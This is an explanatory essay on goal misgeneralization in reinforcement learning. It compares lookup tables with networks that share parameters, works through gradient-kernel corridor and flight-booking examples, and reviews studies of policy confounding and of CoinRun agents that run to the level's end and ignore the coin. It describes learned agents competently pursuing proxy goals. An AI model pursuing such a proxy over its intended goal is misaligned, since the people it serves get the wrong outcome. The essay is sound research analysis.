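A table can represent any finite policy. The essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives multiplication as an example. A programmer can write a procedure that multiplies two numbers from 1 to 100, or calculate all 10,000 products beforehand and look them up. Similarly, we could run a trained network on every state and record its actions in a table.

For a network that sees images, the table would be enormous. The agents that Brown and Young trained receive colour images of 128 by 128 pixels. With 256 levels for each of three colours, there are about 10^118,000 possible images, although only a tiny fraction show a maze. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* notes that even the most efficiently encoded table grows with the number of its entries. Still, the number of images is finite, so such a table is possible in principle.

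If we copied the mouse's network this way, the copy would run to the corner and leave the cheese in exactly the same mazes. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only in terms of trajectories and reward, so either both cases count or neither does. A table can therefore *store* a policy that misgeneralizes its goal.

For Shah and colleagues, the network and its tabular copy could have different capabilities even though they behave identically before tuning. It may be possible to tune the network quickly to go to the cheese, because each correction affects many mazes. Anyone tuning the copy one entry at a time would have to correct the mouse's moves separately in each maze.

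The thesis depends on how the table's entries were produced. *GAZP vs. GLUT* raises the same question about an imaginary lookup table that reproduces everything a human brain does. In the copied table, the network calculated the row for an unvisited maze using parameters shaped by training in other mazes. In a table that Q-learning fills in one entry at a time, the row for an unvisited state still holds the initial values the programmer chose.

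*Discovering Agents* quotes a passage that illustrates a related distinction with a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat won't adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. Similarly, most reinforcement learners would adopt a different policy only if someone retrained them in the changed environment.

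The thesis is therefore a claim about learning, namely that updating table entries separately cannot teach an agent to pursue a proxy in states it never visited. To copy a corridor network into a table, we would need to query the network in all 72 states. The network trained in only eight of them, and its outputs in the other 64 depend on parameters learned in those eight.

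## How shared features carry a proxy into new states

For each pair of situations, the gradient kernel is proportional to how far a small training step in one moves the learner's output in the other. It is zero between any two different entries in a table, but usually nonzero when parameters are shared. Sharing parameters can therefore carry a preference learned in training over to states the agent has never visited.

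### The gradient kernel

Let f(s; θ) be a learner's output for input *s*, where θ is its list of parameters. In Q-learning the input is a state-action pair and the output is its estimated value. The gradient kernel is the inner product of the output's gradients at two inputs, which means that we multiply these two lists of sensitivities entry by entry and add up the results:

K(s, s′) = ∇f(s; θ) · ∇f(s′; θ)

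The kernel is large and positive when changes to the same parameters move both outputs in the same direction, and negative when they mostly move the outputs in opposite directions. It is zero when no parameter affects both.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derive its role from the learning rule. Suppose the learner takes one step at *s*, with error δ and learning rate α:

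θ′ = θ + αδ ∇f(s; θ)

For a small step, the output at another input *s′* changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the parameters:

f(s′; θ′) − f(s′; θ) ≈ ∇f(s′; θ) · (θ′ − θ) = αδ K(s, s′)

The approximation leaves out terms that shrink with the square of the step, so halving the learning rate cuts them to about a quarter.

For a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the feature list φ(s), so the kernel is φ(s) · φ(s′). This kernel stays the same throughout training, and the formula is exact. In a table, each entry has its own feature, which is 1 for that entry and 0 for all others. The kernel between two different entries is therefore zero, and a step changes only the visited entry.

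For a table, the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of inputs has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Achiam and colleagues identify the off-diagonal entries as the source of generalization between state-action pairs.

The same reasoning applies to a learner that stores a policy. REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning algorithm, makes the actions an agent took more probable in proportion to the return that followed. *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives how REINFORCE changes the policy in a state outside the training batch. That state has no return of its own, so the whole change comes through its kernel with the states in the batch.

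### Networks change their own kernel

A neural network's gradients depend on its current parameters, so its kernel changes as it learns. The network can therefore learn which situations to treat alike, whereas in a weighted sum the features fix this in advance. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) shows that a Q-network's kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. The one-step formula still holds approximately for real networks, which have finite width, but predicting the end of training would mean adding up thousands of steps, each with a slightly different kernel.

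Updating a network on one batch can greatly change its outputs on inputs outside that batch. Tang and Berseth (2024) call these changes "churn" in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*. They cite an earlier finding by Schaul and colleagues that a single update of a deep Q-learner changed the preferred action in about 10% of the states in its memory. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) follows one state-action pair through training and finds that its value typically changes even when the pair is not in the batch.

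Engineers often regard it as a nuisance that an update on one input changes the network's outputs on others, because this makes training unstable. Tang and Berseth reduce the effect by penalizing changes in the outputs on a separate batch of inputs. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes their method as suppressing the off-diagonal elements of the kernel matrix, which makes the network a little more like a table. The method often improved learning, but removing the off-diagonal elements altogether would prevent the network from learning anything about new states.

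### The corridor with two shared features

The corridor shows how the same sharing can carry either a proxy or the intended goal into new states. It has nine cells, and the coin is always at cell 9 in training. This time the agent has a policy with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, which it uses in every state. Each action has two features:

- "Towards the coin" is +1 for a step towards the coin and −1 for a step away from it.
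- "Rightward" is +b for a step right and −b for a step left, where b is a positive number that the designer has chosen, perhaps only by choosing units.

An action's score is w₁ times its first feature plus w₂ times its second. A softmax policy takes each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. Left and right have opposite features and so opposite scores. If *h* is the score for going right, then

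P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2h))

In all eight training states, stepping right has the features (1, b) and stepping left has (−1, −b). REINFORCE changes the weights in proportion to the return times the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability. If *p* is the current probability of going right, that gradient is 2(1 − p)(1, b) after a step right and −2p(1, b) after a step left. Both are multiples of (1, b), so weights that start at zero always have the form k(1, b).

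The average update in a state is proportional to

2p(1 − p) [ Q(right) − Q(left) ] (1, b)

where Q is the expected return after each action under the current policy. Going right brings the agent closer to the coin, so the bracket is positive and *k* tends to grow. With the coin on the right, the score for going right is k(1 + b²).

Now put the coin to the agent's left. Stepping right now has the features (−1, b), so its score is −k + b × kb, or

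h = k(b² − 1)

The kernel gives the same result. For the score of stepping right, the kernel is (1, b) · (1, b) = 1 + b² between two training states, and (1, b) · (−1, b) = b² − 1 between a training state and a state with the coin on the left. Every update that makes the agent more likely to step right in training therefore changes what it does when the coin is on its left, making it more likely to step right if b is greater than 1 and more likely to step left if b is less than 1.

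To compare three agents fairly, suppose we train each until its score for going right is 5 in the training states:

| b | Learned weights (w₁, w₂) | P(right), coin on the right | P(right), coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 2) | 0.99995 | 0.998 |
| 1 | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.99995 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | (4, 2) | 0.99995 | 0.002 |

All three agents behave identically in training and in the 28 unvisited states where the coin is to the agent's right. In the other 36 unvisited states, the agent with b = 2 moves right from every cell and stays at the right-hand end, while the agent with b = 1/2 goes to the coin. For the agent with b = 1, the two features cancel, so it steps left or right at random, as a table with random tie-breaking would.

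Changing the training reward changes how these agents behave in unvisited states, which does not happen with a table. If we leave the coin at cell 9 in training but reward the agent for reaching cell 1, *k* becomes negative. When we then put the coin on the left, the agent with b = 2 walks left instead of right. The agent with b = 1/2 walks right, away from the coin, because it has learned to avoid coins.

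Shah and colleagues also require that quick tuning should be enough to make the agent pursue the intended goal, and the agent with b = 2 meets this condition. Suppose we show it four examples of stepping left towards a coin. After each one, we raise the log probability of that step by gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.1. The probability of stepping towards a coin on the left rises from 0.002 to 0.70 in all 36 states at once. With the coin on the right, the agent still goes right 99.7% of the time.

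The agent's starting weights also matter, because training moves the weights only along (1, b) and leaves any component at right angles to that direction unchanged. With b = 1 and starting weights of (0.1, −0.1), the agent steps towards a coin on its left about 60% of the time, however long it trains with the coin at cell 9.

The corridor shows that features that always agree in training can disagree elsewhere, and that the learned weights then determine which one the policy follows. It does not give a general rule for which of two features a learner will rely on. The square of b appears because this learning rule gives a larger feature a larger weight, and the policy then multiplies that weight by the feature again. Another rule could divide the weights differently. A network might also have to construct "towards the coin" from pixels, which could be harder than detecting which way is right.

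### Booking flights with three weights

The flight-booking assistant that Shah and colleagues describe has three weights, θ_cost, θ_stops and θ_night, and books whichever flight has the highest weighted score. It finds the weights by search rather than gradient descent, and it is not a neural network. The customer, Alice, has the weights (−1, −5, −3).

The training data consist of two choices among three flights each. Their features follow from the constraints that Shah and colleagues list, and the last two columns give each flight's score under Alice's weights and under the weights (1, −5, 2) that the assistant happens to learn:

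| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1: booked | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| Choice 1: rejected | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| Choice 1: rejected | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Choice 2: booked | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Choice 2: rejected | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| Choice 2: rejected | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |

Each rejected flight gives one constraint, because the booked flight must score at least as high. After cancelling terms, the four constraints are:

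- 3θ_cost ≥ θ_stops, which appears twice
- θ_night ≥ θ_cost + θ_stops
- θ_cost + θ_night ≥ θ_stops

Alice took the only non-stop flight both times, so a strong enough dislike of stops explains both choices. If we set θ_stops to −5, the only remaining constraints are that θ_cost is at least −5/3 and θ_night is at least |θ_cost| − 5. Both can be positive, so we can't tell from her choices whether she likes or dislikes expensive flights or night flights.

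The learned weights agree with Alice's only on stops, so the assistant can book the worst flight available. For example, suppose all the flights are non-stop, and Alice can choose a day flight that costs 4, a day flight that costs 6, or a night flight that costs 9. She scores them −4, −6 and −12, while the assistant scores them 4, 6 and 11, which reverses her ranking.

Shah and colleagues assume that the search finds these weights, so their example shows that the failure is possible but not that it is likely. But gradient descent would make a similar mistake on the same data. If we model Alice's choices with a softmax over the flights' scores and start from zero weights, the first step is proportional to (6, −4, 2). With longer training, the weights turn towards the direction (3, −17, 12), which separates her choices from the rejected flights by the widest margin. At both stages the assistant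 prefers expensive night flights, because the non-stop flights in the data happened to leave at night and cost more on average than the flights Alice rejected.

Because the three weights apply to every flight, the assistant ranks new flights consistently, and in this case wrongly.

### Irrelevant features in a linear controller

The corridor and flight examples each have two or three features with clear meanings, but an agent that sees images has thousands of measurements, many of which happen to correlate with progress during training. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for moving forward through 47 training levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The parts of the image that most affected the agents' outputs included the timer and background objects such as clouds. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still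 reached the training target of 5,000 points. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

To study the effect in isolation, Song and colleagues added irrelevant measurements to the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The state *s* is a list of numbers, the next state is a linear function of the state and the action, and the cost is a quadratic function of both. In level *i* the agent doesn't see *s* itself. It sees two transformed copies:

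o = (W_c s, W_i s)

The matrix W_c is the same in every level, and W_i is drawn at random for each level. Both matrices preserve all information about the state. The agent's action is a linear function of the observation, a = K o, where K is now a weight matrix, not a gradient kernel.

On a single training level, the agent can work out the right action from either copy, or from a mixture that takes a share α of the action from the first copy and 1 − α from the second. Every value of α gives perfect performance on that level, but only α = 1 carries over to a new level, where the second copy is transformed differently. By default, the first copy had 100 numbers and the second had 1,000.

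Song and colleagues exactly solve a simplified, one-step version. The agent must cancel a random state *s* of *n* numbers, so the best action is −*s*. If the weights start at zero and the agent trains on one level, gradient descent settles on α = 1/2, which splits the cancelling equally between the two copies, the same tie as in the corridor with b = 1. On a new level, the first copy still cancels half the state, while the second adds something close to noise. With *m* training levels, the first copy's share rises to m/(m + 1).

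If the second copy has *p* numbers and the training levels' transformations are mutually orthogonal, the expected cost on new levels simplifies to

(n/2) × (1 + mn/p) / (m + 1)²

An agent that does nothing has a cost of n/2, which is 5 when n = 10. With p = 1,000, training on one level reduces the cost to about 1.26, and training on ten levels reduces it to about 0.05.

Random starting weights make the cost on new levels much higher. Training can't remove the components of the weights that don't affect the training levels, just as it couldn't remove the leftover component in the corridor. If each weight starts as a random number with a variance of 1, these components add about 75 to the cost on new levels after one training level and 50 after ten, which is most of the total.

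On a new level, the second copy becomes noise and pushes the agent in directions that serve no particular goal, so the result is closer to a capability failure and is not yet goal misgeneralization. In the corridor, by contrast, "rightward" kept its meaning in the new states, and the agent could follow it competently.

### Does a larger model help?

To test whether overparameterization, meaning more parameters than the task needs, makes the problem better or worse, Song and colleagues also replaced the single matrix K with a product of several matrices. The product is still a matrix, so the agent can't represent anything new, but gradient descent takes a different path. On the full linear-quadratic problem, adding layers or widening them reduced the gap between training and test performance, and the combined matrix ended up smaller. Adding irrelevant measurements increased the gap roughly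 in proportion to the square root of their number. The one-step formula doesn't predict this growth, which they suggest comes from the more complicated shape of the full problem's cost function.

Larger networks often did better on simulated control tasks too, although the benefit varied with the task and the type of network. In one test, the agent saw only the irrelevant half of the observation, so it could succeed only by memorizing the training levels. A small convolutional network memorized 30 levels but not 50. A deeper one memorized two but not five, and the largest couldn't memorize even two, so adding parameters evidently doesn't always increase memorization.

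Later theory suggests caution in applying lessons from ordinary supervised learning here. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied linear controllers trained from a limited set of starting states, without any irrelevant measurements. They prove that a controller whose weights start at zero still outputs zero in any state at right angles to all the states it encountered in training. This happens because a linear controller's kernel depends on the inner product of two states, which is zero when they are at right angles. A table is the extreme case, in which every pair of different states is at right angles.

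If the system itself carries the agent into new directions during training, the controller can extrapolate very well. Razin and colleagues construct a system with D dimensions that cycles through all of them from a single starting state. After training on runs of H steps, the controller's error in the other directions is at most

4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

of the error of a controller that has learned nothing about them. For D = 10 and H = 90, that is about 3%. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights. In this control problem, the solution with the smallest weights is the one that doesn't extrapolate at all, and policy learning converges to a different one. So even for linear policies, what carries over depends on the states the agent passes through while it learns as well as on the features.

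For neural networks, the later evidence is mostly experimental. Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report preliminary signs that large agents can get worse during training and then improve again. They suggest that extra parameters steer training towards more robust policies, which fits what Song and colleagues found. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) takes a more direct approach and trains the agent to mask out parts of its observation. In most of the games in Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, enough masking improved performance on unseen levels, sometimes dramatically. The method assumes that useful and useless features occupy different parts of the image.

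Better average performance on new levels doesn't necessarily mean an agent has learned the intended goal. Song and colleagues found that larger networks did better on new levels of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is at the right-hand end of every level by default. An agent that had learned to reach the coin would score as well on those levels as one that had learned to reach the end.

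## How a policy network learns to ignore what it will later need

In the corridor, "towards the coin" and "rightward" were the same direction throughout training because the designer always put the coin at cell 9. An agent can also create this kind of correlation itself by settling on a few routes. Some facts about its situation then always occur together, and a network can learn to use one and ignore the other. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. The resulting failures occur in states that the agent could have reached in training, and often did reach before it settled on those routes. Tables and networks therefore differ in what they retain about visited states, as well as in what they do in unvisited ones.

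### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a maze with a start cell on the left and two goals at the far end, one green and one purple. The agent always observes its location, but it sees a green or purple signal only in the start cell. The network receives a stack of past observations, so it can still use the signal later. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other goal, and −0.1 for each step.

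An agent that wanders at random has to remember the signal, since it can arrive anywhere in the maze after seeing either colour. But suppose it settles on going up at once after green and down at once after purple, and then takes the shortest path to the goal. From the second cell onwards, its location reveals which signal it saw. It can walk to the goal on its own side without using the signal, and it loses nothing by doing so. (Other shortest paths share cells, and an agent that took those would still need the signal.)

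For the test, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from the upper cell to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that saw green is then on the purple route, where only the signal indicates that it should go back. The slip has the same effect as moving down or up twice, so the agent could have made this journey in training. *Explore-Go* (2024) calls a test state reachable if the agent could have got there from a training start. The lower row after a green signal is reachable in this sense, but a maze with the cheese in a new square is not, because the mouse can't move the cheese.

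### Enough in general, or enough on the usual route

Suau and colleagues treat a state as a list of variables. A state representation Φ keeps only some of these variables. It is Markov if the kept variables are enough to predict the reward and their own next values, in every state and for every action. In the T-Maze, the signal and the current location together form a Markov representation. It is also minimal, because neither variable alone is enough to make these predictions.

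A π-Markov representation must meet this condition only in the states the policy π visits, and only for the actions π takes there. Under the settled policy, location alone is π-Markov after the first step. In the extreme case of a policy that stands still, neither the reward nor the location ever changes, so a π-Markov representation can drop every variable.

The policy π confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

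R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the predictions of the next values differ in the same way. The left side is the reward to expect when π has brought the agent to a state with the kept values Φ(s). The "do" on the right comes from the theory of causal inference. It means that we set those values ourselves and consider every state that has them, including states π never visits. Suppose Φ keeps only the location. On the left, arriving at the green goal gives +1, because an agent following the settled policy must have seen green. On the right, it gives +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

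The main theorem is that π confounds a π-Markov representation if, in even one state, the representation needs only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation. The proof is by contradiction. If π did not confound the representation, the representation's predictions would hold in every state with the same values of the kept variables, however the agent got there. The representation would then be Markov in general, with fewer variables than a minimal one, which contradicts the definition of "minimal".

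A confounded representation can also include variables that have nothing to do with the task. If an agent always starts in the same cell and repeats the same moves in a maze without randomness, its position depends only on the time, so it can choose every move from the time alone. Suau and colleagues explain the behavior of Song and colleagues' *Sonic* agents this way, since the timer and the clouds both correlated with the agents' progress through a level.

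The theorem shows that a shortcut exists, but not that any learner will take it. Suau and colleagues tested this with experiments in the T-Maze and two other small environments.

### Key2Door and Diversion

Key2Door is a corridor with a key near the left end and a door at the right end. The agent has to fetch the key before it opens the door. It observes only its current location, so it must use its past locations to work out whether it has the key. Every training run starts in the leftmost cell, so an agent taking the shortest route always has the key by the third cell and can ignore its past from there on. In the test, the agent starts in the second-to-last cell without the key.

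In the Diversion environment, the agent observes its full state as eight bits, seven for its column and one for its row. The shortest route runs along the top row, so an agent that follows it can ignore the row bit. In the test, a diversion sign in the middle forces the agent into the bottom row. The row bit records the change, but a network that has learned to ignore that bit will act as if it were still in the top row. Policy confounding can therefore occur without memory or hidden information.

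### PPO improves on the test, then gets worse

Suau and colleagues trained neural networks with two common algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and DQN (a deep Q-learner), and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. PPO trains a policy on the steps it has just taken, here 128 at a time, and then discards them. DQN stores its steps in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it, so it keeps learning from what its earlier policies did.

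In all three environments, PPO's return rose at first in both the training and test versions, but its test return then fell as the agent settled on one route. DQN, with a buffer of 100,000 steps, kept behaving optimally in both versions long after it converged. Its test return was slightly lower, which Suau and colleagues attribute to the longer routes in the test, where each extra step carries a penalty of 0.1.

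With a buffer of only 10,000 steps, DQN's test return fell too. The timing of exploration helps explain why. DQN began by acting entirely at random and reduced the share of random actions to zero over the first 20,000 steps. By step 30,000, the small buffer had lost every step from that period, whereas the large one discarded nothing until step 100,000. With the large buffer, the same network therefore kept training on states that the current policy no longer visited.

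More randomness in training sometimes had the same benefit. In the T-Maze, PPO's test return no longer fell when random moves replaced 20% of the agent's actions. DQN with the small buffer also coped with the ice if it kept taking random actions 10% of the time. Both changes helped in Diversion, but neither solved Key2Door.

To check that the T-Maze network had stopped using the signal near the goals, Suau and colleagues fed the PPO policy the same stack of observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the signal made almost no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect in the top right of the maze, next to the goals. This effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000. Meanwhile, the signal's effect had grown in the start cell, where the agent chooses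 its route.

### Why random moves did not fix Key2Door

A later paper, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), gives numbers that may explain why Key2Door was harder. In its version of the task, the agent can see whether it has the key and starts in cell 2 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 6, where cell 6 is the last before the door. The table shows how often an agent in cell 6 lacks the key, depending on how often it takes the best action. The "advantage" columns are for an agent that ignores the key.

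| Probability of the best action | Visits to cell 6 without the key | Advantage of "right", with the key | Advantage of "right", without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.8% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.1% or less | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In a corridor with two possible moves, an otherwise perfect agent that moves at random 20% of the time still takes the best action 90% of the time, because half of its random moves are right by chance. It almost never reaches cell 6 without the key, so the noise produces hardly any of the experience from which the network could learn why the key matters.

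The advantage of an action is its return minus the average return over the situations that the representation treats as the same. Many policy-learning algorithms train on advantages instead of raw returns because this makes their updates less noisy. Suau proves that the advantage equals

(1 − P) (Q − Q̃)

where P is the probability of this state and action among all those the representation can't tell apart, Q is the return after this one, and Q̃ is the average return after the others. On a well-worn route P is close to 1, so the advantage is close to zero and the network barely changes. A rare step has a much larger effect. With raw returns, every successful step into the door pushes the policy further to the right with full strength, while stepping into the door without the key earns 0 and so produces no push at all.

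In all three environments, PPO networks trained on raw returns did badly in the test, and those trained on advantages did well. This appears to conflict with the earlier result, since PPO normally uses advantages. Suau's explanation is that most PPO programs also normalize the advantages in each batch. Dividing a batch of tiny advantages by their own small spread makes them large again, and in the experiments normalization brought the failure back. Larger batches helped agents trained on raw returns in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the T-Maze. In these small environments, a detail of the update rule decided whether a shared network ignored the key. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

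### What a table keeps

Suau and colleagues name two conditions that make policy confounding likely: function approximation and a narrow range of routes. A function approximator can learn to ignore one of its input variables, whereas a table keeps a separate entry for every state. Designers sometimes merge table entries, but they normally decide how before the agent learns a policy, so the policy can't influence the merging. Suau and colleagues argue this but did not train a table in any of their three environments.

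Suppose an agent in the T-Maze learns with a table that has a row for each combination of signal and location. While exploring, it sometimes enters the lower part of the maze after a green signal, and with enough visits it learns to go back up to the green goal. Later it settles on the upper route and stops visiting those lower states, so their entries stay the same. When it slips on the ice, it would use the old entries and go to the green goal.

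This depends on what the rows stand for. If the table had a row for every complete history and the agent had four possible moves, each signal could be followed by 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of eight moves. After a slip, the agent would probably be in a row it had never updated, so it would use that row's starting values.

A table also keeps only what exploration has taught it. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained tabular Q-learners on a 5 × 5 grid. Every training run started in one corner, and every test run in another. One agent explored by taking random actions at a fixed rate. The other added a bonus to each action's value that shrank as it tried the action more often:

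c √(log t / N(s, a))

Here t is the total number of steps so far, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and c sets the size of the bonus. Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training corner. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the agent with the bonus also reliably found the best route from the test corner. The agent without the bonus did much worse, and its results varied widely. Its table still held what it had learned off the main route, but that was often not enough to find the best route from the test corner.

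### How a network overwrites what it learned

Later training can undo earlier learning in the corridor agent with two shared weights. In the version with b = 2, "rightward" is the larger feature. Suppose early training with the coin on both sides has given the agent the weights (1, 0), so that it steps towards the coin 88% of the time on either side. If the coin is then always at cell 9, every update adds a multiple of (1, 2), and the weights eventually reach (1.67, 1.33). At those weights, the agent goes right 99.98% of the time when the coin is on the right, but goes left only 12% of the time when the coin is on the left.

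The weight on "towards the coin" rose from 1 to 1.67, but the other weight rose faster and applies to a larger feature. A tabular policy that began with the same preferences would still step towards a coin on the left 88% of the time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated overwriting with a DQN agent in two rooms of 20 × 20 squares. The best policy in room one leads from the top left to the bottom right, and in room two it leads the opposite way. The agent observes its position and the room number, so it can always tell the rooms apart. A third of the way through training, they moved it from room one to room two, and its performance in room one collapsed. A linear Q-learner with separate features for each room kept its performance. Its gradient kernel between the two rooms was zero, as in a table, although the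 learner was not tabular.

This can happen even when the task stays the same. Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, trained PPO in a single grid of four rooms and saw it forget abruptly around iteration 80. The value network had overestimated the value of regions the agent seldom visited, and the policy got worse there. The agent then began to avoid those regions, so it never collected the data that would have corrected the estimates.

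Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, found forgetting in every kind of deep learning they tested, including reinforcement learning. They distinguish forgetting from a justified change of prediction, and prove that a learner that updates by exact Bayesian inference does not forget. Such a learner can still apply evidence from one situation to another, so sharing evidence across situations does not by itself make forgetting inevitable. How much a network forgets also depends on the training method. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that fine-tuning large models on a new task with reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning did.

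### Wrong goals and plain errors

The clearest case of a wrong goal is hypothetical. Suau and colleagues imagine an office robot that has learned to fetch coffee and to make copies. It normally reaches the coffee machine by a direct corridor. One day it is sent for coffee but the corridor is blocked, so it goes through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy, having skilfully completed the wrong errand.

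Among the actual experiments, the T-Maze comes closest to goal misgeneralization. An agent that sees green, slips onto the purple route and walks to the purple goal navigates well but earns −1. "Reach the goal on your own side" is a proxy goal that agrees with the intended one on both of the usual routes. But Suau and colleagues report the agents' returns, not their paths, so some of the lost return could have come from dithering.

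Even if the agent walked directly to the purple goal, it might be pursuing the wrong goal, or it might be pursuing the right one but be mistaken about which signal it saw. Behavioural definitions of skilled pursuit do not distinguish between these cases. The test with the swapped signal shows only that the agent had the signal among its inputs and that, near the goals, the signal no longer affected what the agent did.

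Key2Door provides weaker evidence. Suau describes an agent that starts next to the door and moves right to open it without the key. "Reach the door" would be a natural proxy goal, but one step is too little to show that the agent is pursuing a goal. Starting the agent further back, in a maze with several turns before the door, would be a better test.

In Diversion, an agent that ignores its row will keep moving right along the bottom row and miss the goal. As with the corridor walker, the rule "keep going right" explains this behavior as well as any goal does, so the failure is better described as a plain error. The same applies to the four-rooms agent, whose policy got worse because its value estimates were wrong.

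The DQN agent in the two rooms could belong in either category. After training in room two, it might treat room one as if it were room two and walk efficiently to the top left, which would look like skilled pursuit of the wrong goal. Or it might just wander. Its return would be poor in both cases, so we would need a record of where it went to tell which had happened.

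## How policy and value networks learn different wrong goals

Langosco and colleagues watched where their agents went in three video games. In each game, the agent skilfully pursued something other than what had earned it rewards. In one game, the actor (which chooses actions) and the critic (which estimates future reward) had learned different wrong goals from the same rewards.

### An actor and a critic on one network

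The agent receives the game as an image. A large convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, turns it into a list of features. The actor and the critic are two smaller networks that take this list as input. The actor outputs a probability for each action, and the critic outputs a single number, its estimate of the return.

Langosco and colleagues trained both with PPO, which gives them different objectives. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, write them out. The critic minimizes the average of

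[ V(o) − V_target ]²

where *o* is the image, V(o) is the critic's output, and V_target is an estimate of the return that uses the rewards the agent went on to receive. The actor maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

plus a small bonus for staying random. Here A is the estimated advantage of the action the agent took, and ρ is that action's new probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. The "clip" keeps ρ within ε of 1. Langosco and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so the actor gains nothing by making a good action more than 1.2 times as probable in one round of updates.

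The critic influences the actor only during training, through the advantage estimate A and the layers they share. At test time, the actor alone chooses actions.

### Why almost every level is new

The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of each game. The games are modified versions of ones in Procgen, which generates its levels at random. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* and found that agents sometimes needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In an earlier study of the game CoinRun, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), the best agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels. They played about two million different levels, a new one in nearly every run, and none of these were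 test levels.

A tabular agent could not play under these conditions. Suppose its table had a row for every 64-by-64-pixel colour image. A new level would almost always produce images that never appeared in training, so the agent would use its starting values throughout. It would learn little even in the training levels, because 200 million steps spread over 100,000 levels leave only 2,000 steps for each. The tabular Q-learner in Sutton and Barto's small maze needed about 1,700 steps for its first run alone.

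Adding levels would not help much either. Procgen's mazes have no loops, and the largest have 13 × 13 junction squares. Even a 12 × 12 grid allows about 3 × 10⁶³ such mazes, according to OEIS's *Number of spanning trees in n X n grid*. The maze generator can't produce all of these, but CoinRun's generator has about 4.3 billion seeds, or 43,000 for every level in a training set of 100,000.

In CoinRun, a lucky tie-breaking rule couldn't be mistaken for a learned goal, as it could in the corridor, because touching an obstacle or an enemy kills the character. If a table always selected the move right, the character would die at the first obstacle or enemy it failed to clear.

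### CoinRun with the coin moved

The CoinRun character starts at the left of the level and must get past pits, saws and enemies to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with the coin in random places the character could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random seeds did the same.

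Some sensitivity to the coin may have remained. An agent that runs to the end will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. The real agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that. (Training on a few levels with the coin elsewhere reduces the failure a great deal.)

Running to the end of a CoinRun level is stronger evidence of a goal than walking to the end of the corridor, because the right moment to jump depends on the layout and the agent had never seen these layouts. But the behaviour alone doesn't show which goal the agent had learned, since "move right", "reach the end" and "touch the tall wall" all fit it.

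### The critic prefers the wall and the actor runs through it

To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although the maps were hard to read and did not rule out a small effect of the coin.

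The critic had therefore learned to value being at the wall. To test whether the actor had learned the same goal, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. If it had, the agent would stop at the wall or come back to it after passing through. Instead, the agent passed through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. In a typical run, the critic's value estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be.

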